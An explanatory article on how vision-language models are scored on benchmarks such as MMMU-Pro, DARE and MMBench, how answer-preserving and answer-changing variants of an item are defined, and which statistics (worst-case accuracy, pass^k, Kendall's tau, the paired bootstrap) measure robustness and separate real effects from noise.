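# Robustness in vision-language benchmarks: what it is, why it was left out, and which kinds of variation to test

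## Vision-language models and how benchmarks score them

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text as input and answers in text. Researchers compare VLMs using benchmarks, which are fixed collections of questions about images. Each item in a benchmark consists of a question, its image and a reference answer, and a model's score is usually the percentage of items it gets right. Sterz, Pfeiffer and Vulić, who published the benchmark *DARE* in 2025, objected that the standard benchmarks include each question only once and in one form. Such a score cannot show whether the model would still answer correctly if the question were phrased differently or the image were smaller. Robustness is the ability to keep answering correctly when such things change. Knowing roughly how a VLM takes in an image, and in more detail how an evaluator scores its answer, helps explain where these changes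 come from.

### How an image becomes tokens

Before a language model processes text, a program called a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens (words, pieces of words, punctuation marks). The model represents each token as a vector, a long list of numbers. A VLM turns the image into vectors of the same kind and puts them next to the text vectors. According to *BtsPruner* (2026), a paper on making VLMs more efficient to run, most VLMs do this with a vision encoder, a projector and a language model.

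The vision encoder divides the image into small square patches and computes a vector for each. One encoder, which *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses in its experiments, takes images of 336 by 336 pixels and patches of 14 by 14. That makes 24 rows of 24 patches, or 576 in all. Each vector belongs to a place in the image, though it may also carry information about the surroundings, as *ConvCue* (2026) notes. The projector then converts these vectors into the size and kind that the language model uses for words. Some projectors merge neighbouring patches on the way, so that fewer vectors come out than went in. What reaches the language model is a single sequence,

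$$[\tilde v_1, \dots, \tilde v_N, \; t_1, \dots, t_M],$$

where the $\tilde v$ are the $N$ image tokens and the $t$ are the $M$ text tokens. (Some models put the text first.) From there on the VLM works like any other language model: it produces its answer one token at a time, each depending on everything before it.

The parts of a vision-language model are very unequal in size. In one version of Google's open-weight model Gemma 4, the vision encoder has about 550 million of the 25.2 billion parameters, or roughly 2%, according to Hugging Face's *Gemma 4 31B* page. In the input, however, image tokens often far outnumber text tokens, sometimes by a factor of 20, as *AdaptVision* (2025) reports. Higher image resolution generally improves perception but lengthens the sequence further, which increases the computation needed for every question.

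In this design, rewording a question doesn't change the image tokens, so any error the rewording causes occurs in the language model. A change to the image passes through all three parts.

### Visual question answering and the benchmarks that recur

Nearly all of these benchmarks use visual question answering (VQA), in which the model must correctly answer a question about an image. In the open-ended form, the model writes the answer in its own words. In the multiple-choice form, the prompt also lists options, normally with exactly one correct, and the model must return the option label, which is the letter or number of its choice.

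Evaluators like multiple choice because a letter is easy to check, but the options include the right answer, so a model can guess it. Blind guessing among four options is right 25% of the time, and a model with some general knowledge can do much better without looking at the picture. Removing the options can also change how models rank. Rosenthal, Schmidt and colleagues (2025), in *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable*, removed the options from three datasets and compared the rankings of the same models with and without them. Kendall's τ, a measure of agreement that is 1 when two rankings are identical and around 0 when they are unrelated, was 0.67 on one dataset, 0.52 on another and 0.09 on the third.

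Four benchmarks come up again and again in work on VLM robustness:

- VQAv2 (2017) asks short questions about everyday images, and its makers built it to correct a flaw in its predecessor, where "tennis" was the right answer to 41% of the questions beginning "what sport".
- MMBench is a multiple-choice test of perception and reasoning, with most of its items on the perception side.
- BLINK concentrates on visually hard tasks, such as finding the box that encloses an object, judging which images are alike, or telling how the camera moved between two shots.
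- MMMU-Pro consists of 1,730 college-level questions in 30 subjects, each in two settings: once as text with up to ten options, and once as a screenshot or photo that has the whole question inside the image.

Of these benchmarks, only MMMU-Pro still has published scores for the strongest models. Yue, Zheng and colleagues (2024) built it from an older benchmark, MMMU. They first gave MMMU's questions to four text-only language models, without the images. One question asked which group most strongly supported the Grange, represented by the standing figure in a cartoon. Llama-3-70B correctly chose "Western farmers" without the cartoon, using the fact that the Grange was a farmers' movement. Yue and colleagues removed every question that at least three of the four models could answer in most of ten tries. Human experts, with help from GPT-4o, then raised the number of options from four to as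 many as ten, which lowers the chance of guessing correctly.

### One item through the scoring process

Testing companies also run MMMU-Pro, and Vals AI's *MMMU Pro* (2026) describes one such run in enough detail to follow. Its sample item is a history question about which of four explanations (migration, the spread of pathogens, Mongol invasions, famine) best fits the overall trend in an image.

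The first step is to prepare the image. Vals AI replaced a placeholder in the question text with the image file. Software then has to resize the image to fit the vision encoder, and someone has to choose the target size, resampling method and file format. PNG keeps every pixel, while JPEG discards detail to save space. The target size can determine whether a question is answerable at all. If a photograph 4,000 pixels wide is shrunk to 336, a person who was 100 pixels wide ends up about 8 pixels wide, which is narrower than a single patch. Many current models accept much larger images, but larger is not always better. According to *GPT-5.6 Sol 视觉能力暴涨三倍* (钟, 2026), an article on the Chinese technology site IT168, OpenAI told the computer-vision company Roboflow that its model GPT-5.6 Sol becomes unstable on images of 2000 by 2000 pixels or more, and suggested either increasing the reasoning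 effort or shrinking the image first.

Next, the evaluator assembles the text with a prompt template. In the notation of Rosenthal and colleagues, a multiple-choice prompt consists of the question, the options and an instruction, in that order. Each option has a label and a delimiter (such as the full stop in "A."), and a separator, such as a line break, goes between options. There is no standard layout, and at least three are in use for MMMU-Pro. The benchmark's own format has labels like "(A)". Vals AI writes "A." and puts the instruction at the end. The template in EvalScope's *mmmu pro*, the documentation of another evaluation toolkit, has "A)" and starts with the instruction. A tokenizer may split these layouts differently.

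The instruction in the prompt also affects the score. Vals AI told the models to think step by step before answering. In 2024, Yue and colleagues compared prompts with and without such an instruction. With it, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score on the ten-option questions rose from 42.7% to 55.0%, while VILA-1.5-40B's fell. They ran every model both ways and chose to report the higher score, which is defensible.

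The model then generates its response. The evaluator sets the temperature, which controls how random the choice of each token is. Vals AI set it to 0, so that the model should always choose the most probable token, and made one attempt per question. It also capped the output at 8,192 tokens, or 16,384 for models that reason at length before answering. A response that reaches the cap before its last line contains no answer. Rosenthal and colleagues allowed only enough tokens to write an option label.

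After that, a program has to find the answer in the response. Vals AI asked for a last line of the form "Answer:" plus a letter, and searched for it with a regular expression, a pattern that matches certain text. It had to modify the pattern because some models wrapped their answers in formatting marks. Sterz and colleagues had the same problem with responses such as "B", "B." and "B:". They checked 50 responses marked wrong using their own pattern and found that 3 were right. If this small sample is typical, the scoring program caused about one in seventeen of the recorded errors. *HoloCount* (2026), a benchmark for counting objects in images, avoids most of this problem by accepting only an integer.

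The last step is to compare the extracted answer with the reference. Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026), in *VLM-RobustBench*, write the whole procedure as one formula:

$$\text{Acc} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[\,g(\mathcal{M}(I_i, Q_i)) = y_i\,\big]$$

Here $\mathcal{M}(I_i, Q_i)$ is the model's response to image $I_i$ and question $Q_i$, $g$ is the program that extracts an answer from that response, and $y_i$ is the reference answer. The bracket equals 1 if the extracted answer matches the reference and 0 otherwise, and accuracy is the average of these values over all $N$ items. The formula is useful mainly because it includes $g$, which shows that accuracy never measures $\mathcal{M}$ alone. Accuracy also depends on the prompt template, which is part of $Q_i$ and has no symbol of its own.

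String comparison is too strict for open-ended answers, since "four", "4 people" and "there are four of them" can all be the same answer. The usual solution is to have a second language model judge the answers. The testing company Artificial Analysis says in its methods document, *Intelligence Benchmarking*, that it uses a regular expression for multiple-choice questions and an "equality checker" model for open answers. Judge models also make errors. Rosenthal and colleagues acknowledge that they did not systematically validate their judge on every dataset, and that it came from the same family as some of the models under test.

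An evaluator can also skip generation and extraction almost entirely. At each step, a language model computes a probability for every token it could write next, so the evaluator can compare only the tokens A, B, C and D and take the most probable one as the answer. Sterz and colleagues scored models this way alongside ordinary generated text. The method always yields a valid letter, so extraction cannot fail. However, the model cannot reason in writing before answering, and the evaluator needs access to the probabilities, which many companies do not provide for their closed models.

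### What the current scores mean

The strongest models now score close to 90% on MMMU-Pro. Artificial Analysis' *MMMU-Pro Benchmark* lists GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Carbon at 89% and Gemini 4 Argon at 88%. In Vals AI's results as of September 1, 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 led with 90.64%, ahead of Claude Opus 5 with 89.88%. Vals AI puts the standard deviation of its scores at about one point, so that lead is within the noise. Vals AI has since retired the benchmark as saturated.

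The Vals AI figures, however, come from the four-option version of the questions, while the official MMMU-Pro score is the average of the ten-option and screenshot settings. In 2024, Yue and colleagues measured GPT-4o at 64.7% with four options, 54.0% with ten and 49.7% on screenshots, which makes its official score about 52%. Vals AI lists a slightly later GPT-4o at 64.01%, close to the four-option result and about 12 percentage points above the official score, though both numbers are called MMMU-Pro. The gap may well be far smaller for today's leading models, but GPT-4o's old results don't show whether it is.

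Even small models have little room to improve on MMBench. Saxena and colleagues tested nine open-weight VLMs with 4 to 30 billion parameters, and they scored 85% to 91%. The same models scored only 31% to 42% on the ten-option questions of MMMU-Pro when prompted to answer directly.

### One item, six presentations

Counting only the objects that meet a condition is a good test case because people find it easy and the answer is not a matter of opinion. One example question in *DARE* is how many people in a photograph are sitting. The model has to find all the people and count only the seated ones. Human annotators got 92% on questions of this type. Counting is still unsolved for models. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 73% on Roboflow's counting test in August 2026, as 钟 reported.

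Suppose, then, that a photograph shows seven people in a waiting room, four of them seated. The question is "How many people are sitting?" and the options are A. 3, B. 4, C. 5 and D. 7. An evaluator can alter the presentation in at least six ways while the correct answer remains four:

1. Reword the question, for instance to "What is the number of seated people in this picture?"
2. Reorder the options, so that 4 moves from B to D. The correct letter changes, but the correct answer does not.
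3. Replace the labels A to D with 1 to 4. In a counting item this is nastier than it looks, since a response of "4" could now mean four people or the fourth option, which is seven.
4. Rephrase the options, with "there are 4" in place of "4", as Sterz and colleagues did.
5. Ask for the answer in another output format, such as a bare integer or a line of JSON (a structured text format that other software can read), and not as a letter.
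6. Resize the photograph or save it as a JPEG, provided that a person looking at the result can still tell who is sitting.

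## What robustness means and what it does not

Sterz and colleagues define robustness as the ability to perform consistently across variations of a task. This definition does not specify which variations count, and taken literally, it includes a model that gives the same wrong answer every time. In a footnote, they are stricter and expect a robust VLM to answer correctly whatever form the question takes, as long as the correct answer is clear.

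### Staying the same and staying right

Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, set two separate requirements for software that recognises objects in images, such as the vision system of a self-driving car. Correctness-preservation requires accuracy not to fall when an image changes in ways that people tolerate. Prediction-preservation requires the output to stay the same under those changes, whether it was right or wrong.

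In the worked example, ResNet50 (an older image classifier) labelled three photographs and six copies with altered brightness. It was right on one of the three originals and two of the six copies, so its accuracy stayed at 33% and it met the first requirement. It failed the second because its label changed on one of the six copies but on none of the three least altered. Since accuracy stayed the same, that change must have been from one wrong label to another.

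Prediction-preservation is useful when there is no answer key, because an engineer can check it on unlabelled images. It is a bad target for a benchmark, which does have a key, because a model that answers "4" to every counting question never changes its prediction. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) uses a measure with the same property. The paper tests AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks in several steps using tools, and scores their consistency on one task as $(2\hat p - 1)^2$, where $\hat p$ is the share of runs that succeed. The score is 1 for an agent that always succeeds and also for an agent that always fails. The measure is designed to keep consistency separate from accuracy, but someone testing whether a model's answers survive a change of presentation also needs to check that the answers are right.

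So take an item with image $I_i$ and question $Q_i$, and a set $T$ of allowed changes, which includes leaving the item alone. For each change $t$, a rule gives the correct answer afterwards, $y_{i,t}$. A model is robust on this item, with respect to $T$, if

$$g(\mathcal{M}(t(I_i, Q_i))) = y_{i,t} \quad \text{for every } t \in T.$$

As before, $\mathcal{M}$ is the model and $g$ extracts its answer. If the model gets the original version of an item wrong, the item cannot count as robust.

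A change is answer-preserving if the correct answer stays the same, and answer-changing if it does not. In the waiting-room photograph, four of the seven people are seated. Shrinking the photograph slightly is answer-preserving. Changing the question from how many people are sitting to how many are not is answer-changing, because the answer goes from four to three. Reordering the options is also answer-preserving, but it changes the correct letter, which is one reason the definition needs a rule and not just the old answer key. *Towards Causal VQA* (2019) made the same distinction for image edits, calling them "invariant" and "covariant". If the question is about people, painting out a plant would be an invariant edit, while painting out a seated person would be covariant because the number of seated people would fall.

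The all-or-nothing condition also has a precedent in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020), in which experts made small edits to test items, mostly edits that change the answer. One item pairs two photographs with the true sentence that two similarly coloured chow dogs are face to face in one of them. The sentence becomes false if "two" becomes "three" or the dogs become cats. A model passes only if it is right on every member of the set. Gardner and colleagues caution that a failure reveals a flaw, but a pass can't rule flaws out, because nobody can write down every possible variant. The same limit applies to any $T$, so "robust" always means "robust to these changes".

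The definition covers only answers, which Wani, Suglia and colleagues (2026) think is not enough. In *Same Answer, Different Representations*, they found that a VLM can keep its answer while its internal vectors shift a long way. In the worst case, when text was written over the image, the vectors in their smallest model shifted nearly as far as if the image had been replaced with an unrelated one. A model that keeps its answer despite such a shift may still change it after the next change to the image. This is a real concern, and although evaluators can't inspect the vectors of closed models, they can add that next change to $T$ and check whether the answer flips.

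### Accuracy, repetition, confidence, attacks and new domains

Two models can have the same accuracy but differ in robustness. Suppose each scores 80% on each of five presentations of a benchmark. The first misses the same fifth of the items each time, so it is robust on 80% of them, meaning it answers them correctly in all five presentations. The second misses different items each time. If its errors are independent, it is robust on only $0.8^5$, or about 33%, of the items.

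*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) distinguishes run-to-run stability, which is whether the same task gives the same outcome when run several times, from robustness, which is how performance changes under paraphrases, formatting changes and mild shifts. A model could be stable without being robust if it answered B in all 100 runs of one wording and C in all 100 runs of another. Rabanser and colleagues found that, across 15 models, robustness generally improved with size, but smaller models were often at least as consistent from run to run as larger ones. They suggest that larger models vary more because they have more ways of solving a task.

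Calibration is the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. A model that answers each item correctly in six out of ten presentations and reports 60% confidence every time is perfectly calibrated but not robust on any item. In tests by Rabanser and colleagues, calibration had improved noticeably in recent models, but many models remained sensitive to paraphrased instructions.

Resistance to attack is harder to separate, because an attack is also a change to the input, but one chosen to make the model fail. *Benchmarking Large Multimodal Models against Common Corruptions* (2024) distinguishes the two from each other and from a third kind of robustness, performance under distribution shift. In an experiment by Wani and colleagues, a small VLM, Qwen3-VL-2B, performed fairly well under an ordinary change and much worse under a hostile one of the same size. They put boxes over images.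 Empty boxes changed 4.3% of the model's answers, and boxes with random characters changed 6.4%. When the text in the boxes named an answer other than the one the model had given, 19.2% changed.

A model can also be too insensitive, keeping its answer when a change to the image has made that answer wrong. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, studied image classifiers with defences against attack, some with a mathematical proof that no sufficiently small change could alter their output. They then made changes within the proven limit that altered what people saw in the image. The classifiers kept their old answers, as the proof guaranteed, but those answers were now wrong. They also showed that defences against the usual attacks made classifiers worse at detecting such changes.

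Finally, performance in a new domain involves different items, whereas robustness involves different forms of the same item. A model might count seated people correctly in every waiting room, however the item is presented, and still be very poor at counting cells under a microscope.

### Hard cases

Whether a change to an image preserves the correct answer depends on the question as well as the change. Mirroring a photograph doesn't affect how many people are sitting in it, but it does reverse whether the clock is to the left or right of the door. Saxena and colleagues mirrored every image in their MMBench sample without changing the answer key, and accuracy fell by 6.9 percentage points on average. Inverting the colours lowered it by 10.1 points. They read both drops as signs of fragility, but they describe no step that removes questions about left and right or about colour. Some of the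 lost points may come from models that correctly described the altered image, and the published averages don't show how many. In principle, this is easy to fix by swapping left and right in the answer key or dropping the affected questions.

Mild blur leaves the seated people recognisable, but heavy enough blur removes the evidence for the answer "four" because nobody can tell who is sitting. *Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?* (2026) uses 20 corruptions meant to preserve the task, including removing the image completely. Removing the image is a good test of how much a model relies on it, but failing without the image does not show a lack of robustness.

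Hu and colleagues measured this limit with about 2,000 participants. Each participant saw an image for a fifth of a second and decided whether it showed a car. The limit was the amount of visible degradation, on a scale from 0 to 1, at which human accuracy fell significantly. For defocus blur it was 0.98, so people could still spot cars in images that were almost entirely degraded. For random colour changes it was 0.48. These limits hold for one task and one kind of image. On a second dataset, with much smaller pictures, the limit for artificial frost was 0.61 instead of 0.84. Counting seated people needs finer detail than noticing a car, so its limit for blur is presumably lower.

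*DARE* sometimes changes a question's answer options so that a different one is correct. For example, a spoon can be both to the left of a plate and in front of a cup. One version of the question might offer the first description as its only correct option, and another version the second. Each version has a known answer, so the definition applies. But a model that detects the plate and misses the cup will fail the second version because it missed an object, which is a different fault from sensitivity to wording. Sterz and colleagues drew the options at random and assume that the sets are equally difficult on average. This is reasonable for a whole benchmark, but the sets for any one question may still differ in difficulty. Their counting questions avoid this problem because the correct number stays the same and only its phrasing changes.

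**Any number of correct options.** If any number of the four options can be correct, including none, each option is either in or out of the answer. That gives $2^4 = 16$ possible answers, so the chance of a right guess falls from 25% to 1 in 16, or 6.25%. Scores then fall even if the model understands just as much as before. Suppose it knows the full answer to half the items and guesses blindly on the rest:

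$$0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.25 = 62.5\%, \qquad 0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.0625 \approx 53.1\%.$$

The drop of 9.4 points is due to guessing alone. Subtracting the guess rate from the score and dividing by 1 minus the guess rate corrects for this and gives 50% in both cases. *ChEF* (2023), an evaluation framework for VLMs, includes a related measure that compares only the accuracy above random guessing before and after a corruption.

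The 6.25% figure assumes that the model guesses at random among the 16 answers, but Sterz and colleagues calculate that always replying that no option is correct would score about 20% on their questions. The model also can no longer pick the most likely option and has to judge each one. This task is harder, as Sterz and colleagues acknowledge, so a lower score on it is weak evidence of fragility.

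"How many people are not sitting?" differs from the original question by one word but has a different answer. Variants like this belong in a robustness test if the skill and the difficulty stay the same. *Humanity's First Exam*, a benchmark by Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), allows them on that condition. Some would leave them out as new questions, but if $T$ contains only answer-preserving changes, a model can look stable by ignoring whatever changes. It may even ignore the image if it can guess the answer without it. Answer-changing variants catch this. It makes sense to report them separately from answer-preserving ones, because a model fails them by keeping an answer that should have changed, rather than by changing one that should have stayed the same.

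### What makes a variant fair

These cases suggest three conditions. First, someone must know the correct answer to the variant, which rules out mirrored images scored with the original answer key and photographs blurred beyond recognition. Second, the variant must be about as difficult as the original, since otherwise a lower score may only mean that the test got harder. Third, people must find the change easy to cope with, so that a person who can answer the original can also answer the variant. The items themselves can still be hard for many people, as they are on a college-level benchmark like MMMU-Pro.

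Human answers are the main check on all three. For the first, the evaluator gives the item to people who have not seen the answer key. In *DARE*, two annotators answered each counting question, and a third answered if they disagreed. The question was kept only if two annotators matched the original answer. In most other categories, the annotators judged every option separately, so any set drawn from those options has a known answer. Evaluators often check rewordings less thoroughly. For *RECAP* (2026), a method for making VLMs look at the image again while reasoning, GPT-4 wrote five versions of each question, and the researchers reviewed a 20% sample by hand. They replaced versions that were ambiguous or changed the answer, but only in that sample.

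To check whether the variants are harder than the originals, the evaluator compares human accuracy on both. Gardner and colleagues did this for several text datasets. On film reviews, human accuracy fell only from 94.3% to 93.9%. On Quoref, which tests whether a reader can work out whom a passage refers to, it fell from 95.2% to 88.4%. If a model also lost about seven points on Quoref, the edits may just have made the questions harder.

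The same comparison can show that a variant is unsuitable. People scored 82% on *DARE*'s questions about different cultures when they knew that only one option was correct. When any number of options could be correct and three were, they found the complete answer only 18% of the time. Sterz and colleagues attribute this to a tendency to pick one option and stop. Models have a similar tendency, and it would be odd to call them fragile for it without mentioning that people do it too.

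Human checks are expensive, so evaluators limit them. Kelly and colleagues had four people attempt each original question and kept it only if at least three succeeded. They audited the variants for ambiguity and shifts in the task rather than giving them to the same panel. This checks the first condition reasonably well and the third only indirectly.

### Is any change neutral?

A sceptic can object that no variant meets the second condition exactly. A reworded question has different tokens, perhaps rarer words, and may be longer. Requiring the answer in JSON adds a small task. Sterz and colleagues concede that even variations that are easy for humans could change the difficulty. If so, any drop in accuracy could mean either that the model is brittle or that the variant is harder, and a benchmark maker who wants to show that models are brittle can always find a slightly harder variant.

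The objection is correct, but evaluators can measure difficulty and publish it next to the score. One measure is human accuracy, though it is imperfect because the questions that are hard for people can be very different from those that are hard for models. Kelly and colleagues found a negative correlation between human and model difficulty across question types. A second measure is the average performance of many models. For each of their 12 best models, Kelly and colleagues compared how often it got an original question right four times out of four with how often it did so on the variants. The difference was at most 4.5 points. In groups with failures, the original was the most-failed of the four questions about a quarter of the time, as expected by chance if all four were equally hard.

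It also helps to count changes in both directions. If a variant is simply harder, right answers should turn wrong and few wrong answers should turn right. When Wani and colleagues shifted images sideways or vertically, 694 answers went from right to wrong and 618 from wrong to right. The net loss is only 76, so greater difficulty can't explain most of the 1,312 changes. Random sampling can't explain them either, because they scored the model by comparing the probabilities of the options. The rotation results are less clear, because the model did noticeably worse overall, with 390 right answers lost and 262 gained. Only a comparison with people on the same rotated images could show whether the questions had become harder or the model was just unused to tilted pictures.

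## How robustness is turned into a number

Suppose an evaluator tests a model on $N$ items, each in $V$ variants. Let $s_{ij}$ be 1 if the model got item $i$ right in variant $j$, and 0 otherwise. These values form a table with a row for each item and a column for each variant. Most robustness scores summarise this table, and they differ mainly in whether they summarise its columns or its rows.

### Scores for whole variants

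The average of a column is the model's accuracy in that variant, $a_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i s_{ij}$. The mean, standard deviation and range of these accuracies are

$$\bar a = \frac{1}{V}\sum_j a_j, \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{\frac{1}{V}\sum_j (a_j - \bar a)^2}, \qquad \text{range} = \max_j a_j - \min_j a_j.$$

The mean, standard deviation and range of a model's scores can stay the same even when the model misses different items each time. If two models each score 80% in all five presentations of a benchmark, both have a mean of 80% and a standard deviation and range of zero, even if one misses the same items every time and the other misses different ones.

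The standard deviation is also hard to interpret when there are few variants. Sterz and colleagues report that Gemini Flash averaged 71.6% over three prompts on questions about the order of objects, with a standard deviation of 11 points. Scores of 58%, 72% and 85% would give roughly those figures, but so would 79%, 79% and 56%. In the second case, one prompt is bad, and an evaluator could stop using it. A range over 16 variants isn't comparable with a range over three, because adding a variant can widen the range but never narrow it.

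If one variant is the unaltered item, with accuracy $a_0$, the drop for variant $j$ is $\Delta_j = a_0 - a_j$. Saxena and colleagues tested 133 alterations of the image and worried that an average would hide a few very harmful alterations among many harmless ones, so they report the largest drop, $\max_j \Delta_j$, and the severe-failure rate, which is the share of alterations with $\Delta_j > 0.1\,a_0$. Both measures are sensitive to chance. Gemma 3 scored 33.0% on their 532 MMMU-Pro questions, so a loss of 18 answers already counted as a severe failure. The largest of 133 drops would probably be well above zero even if no alteration had a real effect.

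Another option is the relative drop, $1 - a_j/a_0$, which *BRUCE* (Rehman and Shafique, 2026) uses for chemistry and mathematics questions. Falls from 90% to 81% and from 30% to 27% are both relative drops of 10%. On four-option questions, however, blind guessing scores 25%, so the weaker model lost 3 of its 5 points above chance, while the stronger model lost only 9 of its 65.

### Scores for single items

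Worst-case accuracy is the share of items that the model gets right in every variant:

$$W = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \prod_j s_{ij}.$$

The product is 1 only if the whole row consists of ones. $W$ therefore separates the two models above: it is 80% for the one that always misses the same items, and lower for the other. (Saxena and colleagues' largest drop is also a "worst case", but it refers to the worst column, which is 80% for both models.)

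Worst-case accuracy falls as the number of variants grows, even if the variants have no effect. Suppose a model gets 5% of its answers wrong at random, regardless of presentation. Its expected worst-case accuracy is $0.95^3 = 85.7\%$ with three variants, 59.9% with ten and 35.8% with twenty. A worst-case score therefore means little without the number of variants.

One way to judge such a score is to compare it with $a^V$, the value expected if errors in different variants were independent. In *DARE*, each counting question comes with three sets of options. Gemini Flash, scored on its generated answers, got 57.2% of the questions right on one set and 36.4% on all three, compared with $0.572^3 = 18.7\%$ for independent errors. LLaVA 1.6, an open-weight model that Sterz and colleagues scored by token probabilities, got 45.2% on one set and 11.6% on all three, compared with 9.2% for independent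 errors. With 250 questions, the standard error of that 11.6% is about 2 points, so LLaVA's result is barely distinguishable from independence, where success with one set of options has almost no relation to success with another.

Gemini did much better than independence predicts, but 18.7% is too low a bar because it assumes that all items are equally hard. Suppose the model's chance of getting item $i$ right is $p_i$ in every variant. Even if its errors are independent, the expected worst-case accuracy is then the average of the $p_i^V$, and

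$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_i p_i^V \;\ge\; \Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_i p_i\Big)^V,$$

with equality only if all the $p_i$ are the same. If a model is certain to get half the items right and has a 50% chance on the rest, its mean accuracy is 75%. The cube of that is 42.2%, but the model would get 56.3% of the items right three times out of three.

The true $p_i$ in *DARE* are unknown, but we can calculate a second reference point. A model that knows some answers for certain and guesses among four options on the rest would have to know 42.9% of the answers to match Gemini's 57.2%. It would then get 43.8% of the questions right on all three sets. Gemini got 36.4%, which is closer to this figure than to the one expected under independence. For LLaVA, the same calculation gives 28.1%, more than twice its actual score on all three sets. LLaVA was scored by token probabilities, which involves no random choice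 of tokens, and the photograph and question stayed the same, so changes to the options must have caused its different answers.

### pass@k and pass^k

The columns of the table can also be repeated tries at one unchanged prompt. If each try is right with probability $p$, the chance that at least one of $k$ tries is right, pass@k, is $1-(1-p)^k$. The chance that all $k$ are right, pass^k, is $p^k$. An evaluator doesn't know $p$, but can run the prompt $n$ times, count the $c$ right answers, and estimate both:

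$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}, \qquad \text{pass}^k = \frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}.$$

Here $\binom{n}{k}$ is the number of ways to choose $k$ of the $n$ tries, which is zero when $k$ is larger than $n$.

Suppose a model counts the seated people in the waiting room six times and is right five times. Its pass@1 is 5/6, or 83.3%. There are 15 ways to choose four of the six tries. Each choice contains at least three right answers, so pass@4 is 100%. Only five of the 15 choices leave out the wrong try, so pass^4 is 5/15, or 33.3%.

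*A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) explains that estimating pass^4 with the shortcut $(5/6)^4 = 48.2\%$ gives values that are too high on average, because it reuses observed runs as though they were new. If $p$ really were 5/6, six tries would sometimes produce six right answers and sometimes four or fewer. Averaged over all possible outcomes, the counting formula gives the correct value, 48.2%, while the shortcut gives about 57%. However, the counting formula's estimate for a single item varies widely: 100% with six right answers, 33.3% with five and 6.7% with four. It is only informative as an average over many items.

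Kelly and colleagues combine repeated tries with variants. They group their prompts into families of four, run each prompt six times, and multiply the four results:

$$\text{family pass}^k = \prod_{j=1}^{4} \text{pass}^k_j.$$

If the model is right on five of six tries at one prompt and on every try at the other three, its mean accuracy is 23/24, or 95.8%, but its family pass^4 is 33.3%. The test is strict because 16 answers in a row have to be right. A model that was right 99% of the time, with independent errors, would pass it only 85.1% of the time. The score also doesn't show whether the model always fails one prompt or occasionally fails several.

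Kelly and colleagues also compared their results with what they would expect if failures on different prompts were unrelated. Gemini 4 Carbon's pass^4 on single prompts was 93.8%, which would then give 77.4% for families of four. It scored 80.5%, so failing one prompt was only weakly linked to failing its near-copies.

pass@k is a poor measure for multiple-choice questions, because it rewards guessing. A model that guesses at random among four options has a 68.4% chance of being right at least once in four tries.

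### Agreement between rankings

Some evaluators care less about the scores than about which model comes out on top. Kendall's τ compares two rankings of the same $m$ models by looking at every pair. If $C$ pairs are in the same order in both rankings and $D$ pairs are in opposite orders, then, without ties,

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{m(m-1)/2}.$$

The share of pairs that swap places is $(1-\tau)/2$. Rosenthal and colleagues found a τ of 0.09 on one dataset after removing the answer options, so about 45% of the pairs swapped places.

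τ is not affected by a loss that all models share. If every model lost 20 points when the images were blurred, the ranking would stay the same and τ would be 1. It also gives a swap between two models 0.1 points apart the same weight as a swap between models 10 points apart, so a low τ among closely matched models may be mostly noise.

### Telling a real effect from noise

Suppose a model scores 80% on 500 items and 77% after a change in wording. If the evaluator had used different items for the two wordings, the standard error of the difference would be about 2.6 points, and a 3-point drop would be weak evidence of a real change. Using the same items in both conditions is usually much more informative, because hard items are hard in both. If the model gets $b$ of the $N$ items right only before the change and $c$ only after it, the standard error of the drop is roughly $\sqrt{b+c}/N$. If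 the model loses 25 correct answers and gains 10, the standard error is about 1.2 points, so the drop is probably real. If it loses 80 and gains 65, the drop is still 3 points, but the standard error is 2.4 points.

The paired bootstrap does this without a formula. Feng, Lian and colleagues (2025), in *Visually Prompted Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Fragile*, used it to test whether the style of the markers drawn on an image affects accuracy. It has four steps:

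1. Draw $N$ items at random from the $N$ items in the benchmark, putting each one back after drawing it, so that some appear several times and others not at all.
2. Compute the accuracy on these items with the default marker and with the alternative one, and take the difference.
3. Repeat this many times.
4. Take the interval that contains the middle 95% of the differences. If zero lies outside it, the effect is statistically significant.

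Feng and colleagues tried 16 alternative marker styles and report that every model had at least one with a significant effect. Trying so many styles weakens this evidence. If none of them had any effect and the tests were independent, a model would still have a 56% chance of at least one "significant" result. Luck is unlikely to explain the results for all nine models, but an evaluator who tests many variants should correct for how many were tested.

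They also divide the variance of the paired difference by the variance of ordinary accuracy, and read a ratio of 1 or more as a sign that the marker matters at least as much as the choice of items. But the ratio measures how many answers change, so it would be high if a marker turned 80 right answers wrong and 80 wrong answers right, even though accuracy would stay the same.

The paired bootstrap accounts for the choice of items, but a model that samples its answers can also answer the same prompt differently each time. Rerunning the original prompt measures how often this happens. *Probing Collision Grounding in Vision-Language Models for Safe Human-Robot Collaboration* (2026) includes this control in a test of GPT-5.5 on short clips. Answers to three altered prompts agreed with the original answers on 82.5% to 91.7% of the clips. Answers from two repeats of the original prompt agreed with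 them on 88.9% and 90.0%, so much of the disagreement came from the model's randomness rather than the changed wording.

Averaging over repeated runs can also remove some of this noise. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates prediction noise, which comes from the model's varying answers to one question, from data noise, which comes from the choice of questions. For two typical models tested once on each of 164 programming problems, a difference has to be about 11 points to be significant if the evaluator ignores the pairing. Pairing the results by problem lowers this to 8 points, and also averaging over many runs lowers it to between 2 and 4. Wang's measurements come from text-only benchmarks, but the same arithmetic applies to comparing one VLM under two conditions.

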